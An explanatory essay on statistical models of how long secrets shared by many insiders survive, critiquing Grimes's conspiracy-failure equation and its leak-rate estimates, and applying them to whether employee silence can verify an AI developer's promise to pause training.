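# How long a secret shared by many people survives: leak models and covert AI training

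## What it means for a shared secret to survive

A leak model is a formula for the chance that a secret shared by many people has come out by a given date. Its inputs are the number of people who know, how long they have known, and how likely each of them is to talk. The idea that widely shared secrets tend to leak is much older than these models. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, quotes Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that a plot kept secret among many men for a long time is considered "a miraculous thing", and Benjamin Franklin, who thought three people could keep a secret if two of them were dead. Since the late 1980s, a handful of researchers have tried to quantify the risk, first for classified information and later for conspiracy theories.

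The numbers now matter for promises about artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI developer has publicly promised to stop training more powerful models, and several hundred of its employees would know if it had carried on. If months go by and none of them has said anything, how much does that show about whether the developer kept its promise?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several verification methods (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work) that all assume a large group will struggle to collude without somebody disclosing it. They note that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, so there are many who could come forward. They also call the reliability of these methods unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

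The question came up in a mild form on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay was to last at least six weeks and covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company did not promise to stop AI development, which its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether outsiders could know that the pause was real. Perhaps the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next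 weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle.

The two were discussing slightly different things. If the pause merely fell in a natural gap between training runs, the announcement was true and employees had nothing to report. Employees' silence is evidence only about deceptions that at least one of them could recognise. Covert training, which means secretly training or scaling a model while publicly bound not to, is a deception that an employee could recognise.

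### Insiders, leaks and exposure

An insider here is anyone who knows enough to expose the secret, whether or not they take part in it. The engineer who runs a covert training job is an insider, and so is a finance manager who has seen the computing bill and understands which promise it breaks. A technician who replaces failed chips without knowing what the machines are computing is not. Insiders are the starting point because, according to the 2026 paper *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, employees and contractors will probably see many of the risks from advanced AI before auditors, regulators or the public can.

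A leak is any disclosure by an insider to an outsider. It may be deliberate or accidental, as in the news site The Correspondent's example of an email sent to the wrong person. Exposure comes later, if at all, when outsiders who matter know the secret and believe it.

A leak can be very unlikely to lead to exposure. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix on American government secrecy from the early 1990s, estimates the chance of each step between a conversation and exposure. When two colleagues on a classified project chat about work in an airport or at a party, the appendix puts the chance that one of them lets something classified slip at about one in a hundred. It estimates that an uncleared stranger overhears between one in ten and one in a hundred of these slips, which it counts as leaks. The chance that the stranger then passes the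 information to an adversary government ranges from one in a hundred, where foreign agents frequent the local bars, down to one in 100,000. Multiplying these guesses gives a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion that any one conversation exposes the secret to an adversary. The author warns that such values may be good only to within a factor of ten.

A secret can survive a leak if outsiders don't believe it. One of the probability models in Steele (1989), an early paper on managing secrets, suggests that disinformation is a promising way to keep them. That makes sense if outsiders can't tell the true version from the false ones in circulation. A secret can also survive if whoever receives a report doesn't act on it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) lists adequate staff and funding among the things that make a whistleblower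 programme more effective, along with rewards, anonymity and legal protection.

Which outsiders matter depends on who is asking, and the same secret can be out for one audience and safe from another.

A rival state may learn of covert training through its spies and tell nobody. Baker and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear commitments, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Until one of those agencies shared what it knew, one government knew of the violation but it remained secret from the others.

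A secret may instead reach a regulator through legal channels. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced AI to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The laws cover reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a superior. Only the first two are outside the company, so an engineer who reports to her manager is protected but has not leaked anything. Under an international agreement, reports might go to a joint inspection body. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests giving that body anonymous channels for reports of secret AI projects, with financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

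The last audience is the press and the public, and leaks may reach them far more often than they reach a foreign government. The classification appendix puts the chance that a cleared American will deliberately give secrets to an adversary at about one in 100,000, but at one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 if every ordinary Washington leak is also counted. By that rough estimate, the same workforce is ten to a hundred times more likely to leak when the audience includes the press and the public.

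### The simplest model

The simplest leak model does not include time. A 2010 post on the blog The Noisy Channel, *the secret may be to keep fewer secrets*, assumes that each person in an organisation leaks a given piece of information with the same probability, independently of everyone else. In an organisation of 20,000, the chance of a leak reaches 99% even if that probability is slightly below one in 4,000. With the same probability per person, an organisation of 900 has less than a 20% chance of a leak.

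Let p be the leak rate, the expected number of exposing leaks per insider per year. A slip that nobody passes on or a tip that nobody believes doesn't count towards p, so p needs no further adjustment for leaks that don't lead to exposure. Exposure to a rival state and exposure to the press therefore have separate values of p.

Now cut a year into n short slices. In each slice a given insider exposes the secret with probability p/n, and so gets through the whole year without doing so with probability (1 − p/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices become thinner, this product settles at exp(−p), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Over t years it is exp(−pt). If there are N insiders and none of them affects any other, the chance that all of them keep quiet is N of these terms multiplied together:

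S(t) = exp(−pNt)

S(t) is the probability that the secret is still safe after t years, and the chance of exposure by then is 1 − S(t).

If 100 insiders each have a leak rate of 1% a year, the expected number of exposing leaks in a year, pN, is 1. The chance that the secret lasts a year is exp(−1), or 37%, so the chance of exposure is 63%. Exposure is not certain because the average of one leak includes years in which two or three insiders would have talked, which offset the years in which nobody does.

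The hazard is the current rate of exposure for a secret that has survived so far. In this example it equals pN, or one per year, which gives about an 8% chance of exposure in any given month. The survival curve plots S(t) against time, and here it falls to 61% at six months, 37% at one year, 14% at two years and 5% at three. The half-life is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. It equals 0.693 divided by pN, which is a little over eight months here.

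A person-year is one insider holding the secret for one year. The formula contains N and t only as a product, so for a given leak rate, the chance of exposure depends only on the total number of person-years. A hundred insiders for one year, fifty for two years and 1,200 for a month all come to 100 person-years, and at a leak rate of 1% per person-year, each secret has a 63% chance of exposure.

Under this formula the hazard is constant, so a secret gets neither safer nor more fragile with age. If the hundred insiders have kept quiet for a year, the chance of exposure during the next year is still 63%.

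For an imaginary developer with 300 insiders, the chance of exposure works out as follows.

| Leak rate per insider per year | After six weeks | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 78% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the developer is cheating, and six months pass without a leak. An honest developer has nothing to leak, so silence is certain. If the developer is cheating and the leak rate is 1%, the chance of six months of silence is only 22%, so the observer's suspicion should fall from 20% to about 5%. At a leak rate of 0.1% it falls only to 18%, and at 0.01% it hardly changes. The silence of 300 people can therefore be strong evidence of honesty or almost none, depending on the leak rate, which nobody can look up.

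An observer can also ask insiders to explicitly deny that secret work exists, rather than rely on their silence. Scher proposes that organisations likely to do forbidden research should periodically submit signed statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no such work is under way or planned. An insider who would otherwise have said nothing must then either refuse to sign or lie.

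### What the formula takes for granted

Anyone who uses exp(−pNt) accepts five assumptions.

1. The number of insiders is fixed. Nobody joins the secret, and nobody retires, dies or forgets.
2. Every insider has the same leak rate. The classification appendix makes this assumption openly and defends it on the ground that everyone concerned holds a security clearance; officials should not have cleared anyone they had reason to suspect.
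3. Insiders are independent. One person's silence or disclosure tells us nothing about another's. This is what allowed the multiplication of N separate probabilities, and how well it fits real organisations is a question of its own.
4. The leak rate stays constant over time, so the first week is as dangerous as the five-hundredth. Grimes calls such a process memoryless.
5. One leak is enough. A single exposing leak ends the secret at once, and a run of half-believed rumours never adds up to one.

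The formula also counts only leaks by insiders. Grimes, whose equation starts from the same inputs, says that third parties might also uncover a plot but that he leaves them out. This omission biases his figures toward longer survival, because discovery by outsiders can only shorten a secret's life.

If insiders leak independently and at the same rate, the hazard is proportional to the number of insiders. Some early models were not linear. Steele includes one in which the likelihood of disclosure grows as the square of the number who know, and the classification appendix reaches much the same result for overheard conversations. It argues that slips happen when insiders talk to each other, so the model should count pairs of people. A hundred insiders make 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Because nobody on a project of 10,000 meets all their colleagues, the appendix suggests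 counting at most around a hundred people.

The two approaches differ most for small groups. If only one person knows the secret, the pair-based approach has no conversations to overhear, which the appendix notes agrees with Franklin. Under exp(−pNt), that person still leaks the secret at rate p.

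## Grimes's equation for how fast a conspiracy fails

The best-known leak model is exp(−pNt) with one term changed. The change makes a negligible difference for a few thousand insiders, but for several hundred thousand it can double or triple the time a secret seems likely to last.

David Robert Grimes, the model's author, was a physicist working in cancer research at Oxford who also wrote about science for the public. Believers in science-related conspiracies often wrote to him. According to *Too many minions spoil the plot*, the University of Oxford's announcement of his results, their messages led him to ask whether large conspiracies could survive at all. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), Grimes assumes for the sake of argument that a conspiracy exists and calculates how long it would last. For example, he estimates how many years NASA's staff could have kept quiet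 if the moon landings had been faked and everyone who worked there knew.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Hagen (2022) complains that the BBC, the Washington Post and Wired all covered Grimes's article uncritically. He thinks the article may be the best case anyone has made that conspiracies tend to fail, but he rejects its argument.

### Building the failure curve

Here p is the chance that one insider exposes the secret in a given year. If N insiders act independently, they all keep quiet for the year with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them exposes the secret is

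φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of failures per year and puts it into the standard Poisson formula for rare, independent events. That gives the probability L that the conspiracy has failed by year t:

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

The only difference from the simplest model is that φ stands where pN would otherwise be.

Suppose 5,000 people share a secret and each has a five-in-a-million chance of exposing it in a year. Then φ is about 0.025, and the chance of failure is 22% after ten years and 71% after fifty.

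Some plots need constant upkeep. Drug companies hiding a cure for cancer would have to replace anyone who retired, so N stays fixed. A faked event is different, because nobody new has to learn about it and the people who took part gradually die. For this case Grimes uses a Gompertz curve, a standard description of human mortality in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age:

N(t) = N₀ · exp[(α/β)(1 − exp(β(t + a)))]

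N₀ is the number of insiders at the start, and a is their average age at the event. With his values of α = 0.0001 and β = 0.085, the risk of death doubles about every eight years. Roughly two-thirds of a group aged 40 at the event are still alive 29 years later.

In the last version somebody is getting rid of the insiders, and their number halves at regular intervals:

N(t) = N₀ · exp(−λt)

Here λ is 0.693 divided by the halving time. Grimes doubts that this could work in practice, because killing the insiders would be a second conspiracy and the survivors would presumably panic. To model the panic, he lets each survivor's p grow at the same rate λ at which the group shrinks. The two effects then cancel almost exactly, because half as many people, each twice as likely to talk, produce the same hazard as before.

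### Four alleged conspiracies

Grimes set p at 4.09 in a million per insider per year, the lowest of three estimates he drew from exposed conspiracies. He chose the lowest to favour the conspirators. He then applied the equation to four popular conspiracy theories and counted a plot as failed once its chance of failure reached 95%.

| Alleged conspiracy | Insiders | Years to 95% failure |
|---|---|---|
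| Vaccine dangers hidden by two public health bodies | 22,000 | 34.78 |
| Climate change faked by climate scientists alone | about 29,000 | 26.77 |
| Climate change faked by scientific bodies as well | 405,000 | 3.70 |
| Moon landings faked | 411,000 | 3.68 |
| Cancer cure suppressed | 714,000 | 3.17 |
| Vaccine dangers hidden by drug companies as well | 736,000 | 3.15 |

Grimes also calculated how many people could share a secret while keeping the risk of exposure at or below 5%. The equation gives 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten, 251 for fifty and 125 for a century. Each limit is about 12,500 person-years.

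Grimes's figure of 411,000 insiders for the moon hoax counts everybody who worked on NASA's programmes at their peak in 1965. Hagen sees no reason why more than a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal a faked landing. This objection changes the result far more than any dispute about the algebra. With 300 insiders, the same equation takes about 2,400 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

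Grimes has a better defence for the scientific theories. If a few researchers falsified climate data, he argues, other scientists would find out when they examined it, so the whole field would have to be in on the fraud. Hagen doubts that scrutiny is so reliable, particularly when everybody expected the false result. He also points out that if one company discovered a cure for cancer and hid it, employees of the seven other companies on Grimes's list would have no obvious way of knowing. Grimes's assumption is reasonable where many independent groups can check a claim, but in the cancer theory, only the company's own staff have seen the cure.

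### The curves that fell

Grimes's original graph showed failure curves for a constant group, an ageing group and a group that halved every ten years, each starting with 5,000 insiders and a p of five in a million. The constant group's curve rose steadily, but the other two oddly rose and then fell. The ageing group's curve peaked at 38% after 29 years. The halving group's peaked at 12% after 14 years and, by the formula, was below 4% by year 50. Grimes took these falls to be real, and explained that the secret became safer as fewer people were left to betray it.

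On January 29, 2016, three days after the paper was published, readers began to object on the journal's website. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip (2016), showed that the falls in L on the graph were impossible. L is the probability that the secret has come out by a given year, and a secret that is out by year 14 is still out in year 50. Jones compared the graph to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life if the doctors wait long enough.

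Grimes mistakenly used exp(−φt), which holds only if φ is constant, with a φ that shrank with the group. His formula therefore applied the final year's hazard to every earlier year. In the group that halves every ten years, 2,500 of the original 5,000 people are left after a decade. The formula treats the group as if it had 2,500 people throughout, which gives 25,000 person-years. The true total is about 36,000, because the group was larger until the end of the decade.

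The science writer Martin Robbins found the same thing when he wrote a small computer simulation to test the model. His article, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017), was already circulating in January 2016. In it, he blames the journal's reviewers more than Grimes. He was also annoyed that the result had spread so widely. A speaker on BBC radio had used it to argue for the resurrection of Christ, saying that so many witnesses could not have kept up a deception for two thousand years.

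To repair the formula, one adds up the hazard over time:

L = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt)

The integral runs from the start of the conspiracy to year t. If φ is constant, the integral equals φt and the equation is unchanged. If the group is shrinking, the probability of exposure rises more and more slowly and then levels off. In Grimes's example, it levels off at about 30% for the halving group and about 56% for the ageing group. These are the chances that the secret ever comes out through an insider.

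Grimes replied to Jones within an hour and a half. He agreed that a changing group needed a different kind of Poisson process and said he would look into it after his annual leave. But he noted that his results and conclusions were based on a constant number of insiders, for which the original formula was correct. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, also thought its conclusions should stand. He wrote that correcting the error would raise the two faulty curves, so the original analysis had been conservative.

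Robbins replied that if a major error in a model makes no difference to the results, nobody has tested the model properly. Under the equation, none of the alleged conspiracies lasted long enough for conspirators' deaths to affect the results. He compared Grimes to a Newton who proposed that everything falls to the ground within two seconds, but tested the law only from a height of one metre. Without the faulty sections, the model was just a standard probability curve with three doubtful estimates of p plugged into it.

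The economist Richard Tol added that even a correct treatment would not have been new. The statistician David Cox had published survival models with time-varying probabilities in 1972, in a paper since cited more than 40,000 times. Jones asked how the article had passed peer review, given that a falling curve implies negative probabilities and Grimes had discussed the fall openly.

In a longer reply on February 4, Bauch argued that applying old mathematics to a new subject is still new research, and that as far as he knew nobody had applied a Poisson process to conspiracy theories before. He added that the paper gave three estimates of p where there had been none. Tol agreed that the estimates were the paper's contribution, but he thought there were too few to support any conclusion and that promoting the work in the popular media had been a mistake.

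Bauch was right about the four alleged conspiracies. Grimes modelled the moon hoax with both a constant group and an ageing one and got 3.68 years each time, because few people aged 40 die within four years. But Robbins was also right to complain that the part of the model that distinguished it from a textbook formula made no difference to how long any of the four would last. Bauch's claim that the error was conservative holds only for shrinking groups. In a growing group, the final year has the highest hazard, so applying that hazard to all the earlier years overstates the chance of exposure.

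Grimes (2016) replaced the faulty formula with the integral in *Correction* on March 1. He said his conclusions were unaffected and that a large group was less likely to hide even a single event than he had first suggested.

Grimes was right that secrecy is harder than he had first calculated, although one of the corrected numbers seems to show the opposite. The original paper, and the university's announcement of it, said that a cover-up of a single event would exceed a 5% risk of failure with more than about 650 participants. The correction raised this limit to about 1,328, but the old number was for all time and the new one is for the first ten years. For a like-for-like comparison, the corrected formula has to run until the whole group has died, which gives a limit of about 380 people.

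### A probability in place of a rate

The correction did not change φ, which has a separate error. The Poisson formula requires the expected number of leaks per year, but φ is the probability of at least one leak in a year.

For the moon hoax, the model gives two different chances of exposure in the first year. With 411,000 insiders and a p of 4.09 in a million, φ is 0.81, which by Grimes's own derivation is the chance that somebody exposes the hoax in that year. But putting φ = 0.81 and t = 1 into his formula for L gives only 56%.

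The expected number of leaks in that year is pN, or 1.68, but φ is a probability, so it stays below one however many insiders there are.

Researchers in other fields routinely convert between probabilities and rates. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a model of blood clots after hip and knee replacements, turns a probability P over a period t into a rate with the formula r = −ln(1 − P)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Applying the same formula to φ over one year gives −N·ln(1 − p), which is practically pN for any small p. Grimes omits this conversion, which would have turned his model into the simplest one.

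The Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel noticed this within a week of the paper's publication. A footnote in its post *lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) gives the correct exponent for a constant group and explains that the mistake delays the predicted exposure of the largest alleged conspiracies. When the official correction appeared in March, a comment under the post noted that the formula was wrong again.

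Because φ cannot exceed one per year, no conspiracy in the model can reach a 95% chance of failure in less than 3.0 years (the natural logarithm of 20), even if all eight billion people on Earth are in on it. The minimum for a 50% chance is a little over eight months, though the comment on Kloptdatwel puts it at about four. The limit on φ is why the large conspiracies in Grimes's results take similar lengths of time to fail. The version of the vaccine theory that includes drug companies has 79% more insiders than the moon hoax, but reaches a 95% chance of failure only 14% sooner.

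With the plain rate pN, the moon hoax reaches a 95% chance of failure in 1.78 years instead of 3.68, and the suppressed cancer cure in 1.03 years instead of 3.17. For climate scientists alone the change is small, from 26.77 years to about 25.2. Grimes also used φ when he estimated p. Redoing that estimate with the plain rate lowers p slightly, to 3.85 in a million, and the moon hoax then takes 1.89 years.

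The error in Grimes's equation grows with pN, the expected number of leaks a year. At 0.1 leaks a year, the equation overestimates how long a secret lasts by 5%. At one leak a year the overestimate is 58%, and at three the estimate is more than three times the correct value. For the imaginary AI developer with 300 insiders, Grimes's p gives an expected 0.0012 leaks a year, so the error is less than 0.1% and can be ignored for groups of that size.

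### Weeks instead of years

This model wrongly makes the time a secret lasts depend on whether it is measured in weeks or years, because φ cannot exceed one per unit of time, whatever the unit is.

In his 2021 paper on COVID conspiracy theories, Grimes measured time in weeks instead of years. He scaled his yearly p, apparently rounded to 4 in a million, down to 7.69 in 100 million per insider per week, and kept the same expression for φ. One theory he considered was that telecoms companies were hiding a link between 5G and the virus. He counted 2.13 million employees at ten companies and calculated that such a plot would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 20 weeks. If he had kept to years, the calculated time for the same people with the same tendency to talk would have been nearly eight times as long.

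| Unit of time in the equation | Time to 95% for the telecoms plot |
|---|---|
| Decade | 30 years |
| Year | 156 weeks |
| Month | 26 weeks |
| Week | 20 weeks |
| Day | 18.6 weeks |
| None (plain rate pN) | 18.3 weeks |

As the unit of time gets shorter, the equation's answer approaches the one from the plain rate. Two people hardly ever leak the same secret on the same day, so over a single day the probability of a leak and the expected number of leaks are almost equal. Changing to weeks therefore removed most of the error. Six of the seven combinations of conspirators that Grimes considered in 2021 reach 95% in less than 156 weeks, or three years, which the equation could not give when time was measured in years.

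It also means that readers cannot compare the two papers directly. The 2016 paper estimates that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 3.17 years, or 165 weeks. The 2021 paper estimates 45 weeks for 886,640 employees. Adding a quarter more people therefore appears to cut the time by almost three-quarters. With the plain rate, the time falls from about 53 weeks to 44.

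### A conspiracy that keeps recruiting

The 2021 paper also has a new kind of group, one that grows. Grimes reasoned that if COVID were a hoax, everyone who did research on it would have to join the deception, and more scientists were publishing on it every week. He took the cumulative number of COVID papers from LitCovid, a database that tracks them, and assumed that each paper brought in three new authors. This gave him

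N(t) = N₀ + 383·t^1.714

where t is in weeks and N₀ is the fixed number of other conspirators, such as the staff of public health bodies. The formula starts with 383 researchers in the first week and reaches about 330,000 after a year.

The hazard now rises as the secret gets older. This case needs the corrected formula, with its integral, because the number of insiders changes every week. For public health bodies and researchers together, Grimes finds a 50% chance of exposure after 50 weeks. His original 2016 formula would have given 75%, because it would have treated everyone who had joined by week 50 as an insider from the start.

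A conspiracy of public health bodies alone, with about 53,000 staff, would take 740 weeks to reach 95%. Adding the researchers shortens that to 97 weeks. The shorter figure depends on a good deal of extrapolation, because the paper came out about 60 weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, and the formula implies that nearly a million researchers would know the secret by week 97.

Growth in the number of insiders also changes the shape of the survival curve. With a fixed number, a secret always takes 4.3 times as long to reach a 95% chance of exposure as to reach a 50% chance. For the public health bodies alone, those times are 740 and 171 weeks. With researchers joining every week, they are 97 and 50 weeks, a ratio of less than two.

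## Leak rates estimated from three exposed conspiracies

Grimes took his values of p from three American scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that spied on internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had observed Black men with syphilis for decades without properly treating them or telling them what they had. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, which had helped put innocent people in prison.

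An exposure date doesn't give a leak rate by itself. Grimes had to assume how likely each secret was to have come out by the time it did, and he chose at least 50%. If L is exactly 50%, his equation gives φ = 0.693/t, and sharing that risk among N insiders gives

p = 1 − (1 − 0.693/t)^(1/N)

PRISM had run for about six years, so φ, the chance each year that somebody exposes it, is 0.116. Divided among the 30,000 people Grimes counted, that is 4.09 in a million per person per year.

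| Case | Insiders | Years | Person-years | p, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 |

The estimated leak rates for PRISM and Tuskegee are close by coincidence. Each estimate depends almost entirely on person-years, and the two totals are similar, with 180,000 for PRISM (30,000 people over 6 years) and 167,500 for Tuskegee (6,700 people over 25 years).

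Grimes calls these values lower bounds because he assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. But half of all secrets come out before their half-life. If Snowden came forward before PRISM's half-life, the true leak rate was below 4.09 in a million. Even if every other assumption holds, each of the three bounds is as likely to be too high as not. The lowest of the three has a seven in eight chance of being a true lower bound, but only if all three organisations had the same leak rate. For PRISM alone, a lower bound with 95% confidence would be about 0.28 in a million.

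### What a 60-fold spread does to the results

The FBI value is 60 times the PRISM value. Grimes used the PRISM value so that if a plot still looked likely to be exposed, nobody could blame an unfair choice of p. This is reasonable as long as the lowest value really is low. The choice greatly changes the times to a 95% chance of exposure, which are calculated here with the plain rate pN instead of φ.

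| Insiders | At 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,400 years | 41 years |
| 5,000 | 146 years | 2.4 years |
| 22,000 (two public health bodies) | 33 years | 7 months |
| 411,000 (NASA) | 1.8 years | 11 days |

Grimes writes in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". But at the value of p he used, a secret with 1,000 insiders has a half-life of 169 years. Its chance of exposure reaches 5%, the threshold he uses elsewhere in the paper, after about 12 years, which few people would call quick failure. At the FBI value, the half-life is 2.8 years and his claim would be fair.

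Because p is so low, small groups are very unlikely to be exposed. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022), the philosopher Ross uses Grimes's method to calculate that a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. A plot of that size to kill President Kennedy would have only about a 4% chance of being exposed within a century of his death.

### How many people knew, and for how long

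For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as the number of insiders. He says that far fewer people would have known about the programme, and that he took the maximum to keep p low. Robbins thinks the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 insiders, p is 409 in a million, which is higher than the FBI value. The 30,000 figure may not even be a maximum, because it leaves out contractors such as Snowden.

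For Tuskegee, Grimes used 6,700, the modern number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, because he could not readily find historical figures. The study mainly involved the much smaller venereal disease division. He also counted the secret's duration from 1947, reasoning that the study became unethical only when doctors had penicillin and withheld it. Hagen calls this a moral error, because the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932.

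Hagen is right about the ethics, but the date is wrong for a leak model in any case, because an insider could have exposed the deception in any of those 40 years, whatever anyone thought of it. Counting all 40 years lowers p to 2.6 in a million, below Grimes's supposed minimum. The alleged cover-up by two public health bodies would then take 54 years, instead of 35, to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

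Hagen thinks the longer duration refutes Grimes outright. He argues that if 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, nobody can safely dismiss an alleged conspiracy of similar size and age. His conclusion is correct, but it doesn't contradict Grimes's equation. At a leak rate of 4.09 in a million per insider per year, a secret with 6,700 insiders has about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years, which is too high to justify dismissing such a conspiracy.

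Tuskegee's place in the sample is doubtful because researchers published papers about the study in medical journals while it was going on. Dentith (2019) points out in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that the cover-up consisted of not telling the patients. Any doctor who read the papers may have known enough to expose the study, so the insiders included an unknown number of people outside the Public Health Service. Their silence is weak evidence of how well people keep secrets. Hagen suspects that many of those involved still believed the study was justified even after penicillin became available, in which case they would have seen nothing to reveal.

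The FBI case is the smallest and the least certain. The best-documented abuse involved 28 hair analysts, at least 26 of whom gave misleading testimony. But Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis, so Grimes used a modern figure for the laboratory's whole staff, about 500. He dated the conspiracy from 1992, when Whitehurst started writing to his superiors about the problems. He considered 1932, when the laboratory opened, but thought it unrealistic to assume anyone knew then that the methods were unsound.

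With 500 people and 66 years, p is 21 in a million, and with 28 people and six years it is about 4,400 in a million. The possible values for this one case therefore span a factor of about 200, more than three times the spread between Grimes's three cases.

Grimes counted whole workforces, so he measured a leak rate per employee, but the p in exp(−pNt) is a rate per insider. For the imaginary AI developer, whose 300 insiders all know the secret, his rate gives a 0.06% chance of exposure in six months. If only one in a hundred NSA employees knew about PRISM, the rate per insider was about 409 in a million, and the chance rises to 6%. Even then, six months of silence would lower an observer's suspicion only from 20% to 19%.

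### Warnings that changed nothing

Insiders had raised the alarm in all three cases before the public took notice. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. He lost his job after he went to the Department of Justice, and according to Hagen it took ten years for him to be vindicated. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Bill Jenkins, who also worked for the Public Health Service, joined other Black professionals in sending an editorial about the study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing happened, according to the historian Susan Reverby, whom Hagen quotes.

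Several people had blown the whistle on the NSA before Snowden. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the phone company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information, and the government prosecuted Drake. Hagen believes that Snowden succeeded where they failed because he brought proof. Klein's allegation predates the six years that Grimes counts, so it is better evidence about NSA surveillance in general than about PRISM. But if the secret was the surveillance in general, it had lasted longer than six years, which is another problem with the estimate.

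Whitehurst's letters to his superiors stayed inside the FBI, so they were not leaks. The editorial and Klein's allegation were leaks, but neither exposed the conspiracy it concerned. Grimes's own cases therefore contradict his assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy.

Earlier disclosures that failed don't necessarily invalidate his estimates, because p counts only exposing leaks and he dated each case by the disclosure that finally worked. Applying p elsewhere is a problem because it combines how often insiders speak up with how often outsiders believe them, and we can't separate the two using these three cases. Employees of an AI company might speak up more readily than NSA staff, and reporters might take them more or less seriously.

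Dentith objects that none of the three men was a conspirator. Whitehurst had not taken part in the fraud he reported, Buxtun was a worried official, and Snowden discovered a programme that others had set up. Dentith concludes that the cases don't measure what Grimes wanted to measure. Hagen considers this partly unfair, because all three worked within the institutions involved. Since insiders need not take part in the secret, the objection mostly fails as a criticism of p. It does make N harder to count, because N must include people who might stumble on the secret as well as those who took part.

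### Pooling the three cases

One can also pool the three cases instead of choosing one. On Grimes's figures, the secrets lasted a total of 350,500 person-years and were exposed three times, which gives 8.6 leaks per million person-years, about twice the value he used. The estimate is higher partly because it counts each exposure as one leak, while Grimes's 50% assumption in effect counts it as 0.693 of a leak. Most of the remaining difference comes from the FBI case, which supplies a third of the exposures but less than 1% of the person-years.

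Three events are too few to estimate p precisely. The usual 95% interval for a Poisson count of three is 0.62 to 8.77, which gives a range for p of roughly 1.8 to 25 in a million. Grimes's value of 4.09 in a million is well inside that range, and the FBI value of 245 in a million is far outside it.

The true uncertainty is wider, because pooling assumes that all insiders are equally likely to talk. At the pooled rate of 8.6 in a million, the FBI secret had only a 2.5% chance of coming out within six years, so the FBI laboratory's staff may have been more likely to talk than the NSA's. Three cases are too few to tell, because even if all three secrets had the same leak rate, the longest would outlast the shortest by a factor of 60 or more, measured in person-years, about 7% of the time. If leak rates do differ, an interval for the average rate doesn't bound the rate for the next secret.

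The calculation also treats the headcounts and dates as facts. Suppose 300 people knew about PRISM, 670 knew about Tuskegee for 40 years, and only the 28 hair analysts knew about the FBI's problems. The figures of 300 and 670 are invented, but they are no less plausible than the ones Grimes used. The total is then about 28,800 person-years, and the pooled estimate is 104 in a million, four times the top of the interval. Keeping his headcounts but using the longest durations, 40 years for Tuskegee and 66 for the FBI, lowers the estimate only to 6.2 in a million. Uncertainty about how many people knew therefore affects the estimate far more than uncertainty about the dates.

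Finally, the cases are an unusual sample. Robbins notes that they all come from large American institutions, two of which work in security or law enforcement, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it can have severe consequences. None of the plots involved only ten or twenty people. There is no particular reason to think the sample represents technology companies or governments outside the United States.

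### The secrets that never enter the sample

Grimes could only use exposed conspiracies. This raises his estimate of the leak rate p, much as studying only patients who died would make a disease look deadlier than it is.

If 100 secrets each had 10,000 insiders and a true leak rate of one in a million, about ten of them would come out within ten years, on average after a little under five years. A researcher who knew only about those ten would calculate a leak rate of about 20 in a million, because the other 90 supply most of the evidence that people can keep quiet. Likewise, if each of Grimes's three cases had nine unexposed counterparts of the same size and age, the pooled estimate would fall from 8.6 to 0.86 in a million, about a fifth of his "lower bound".

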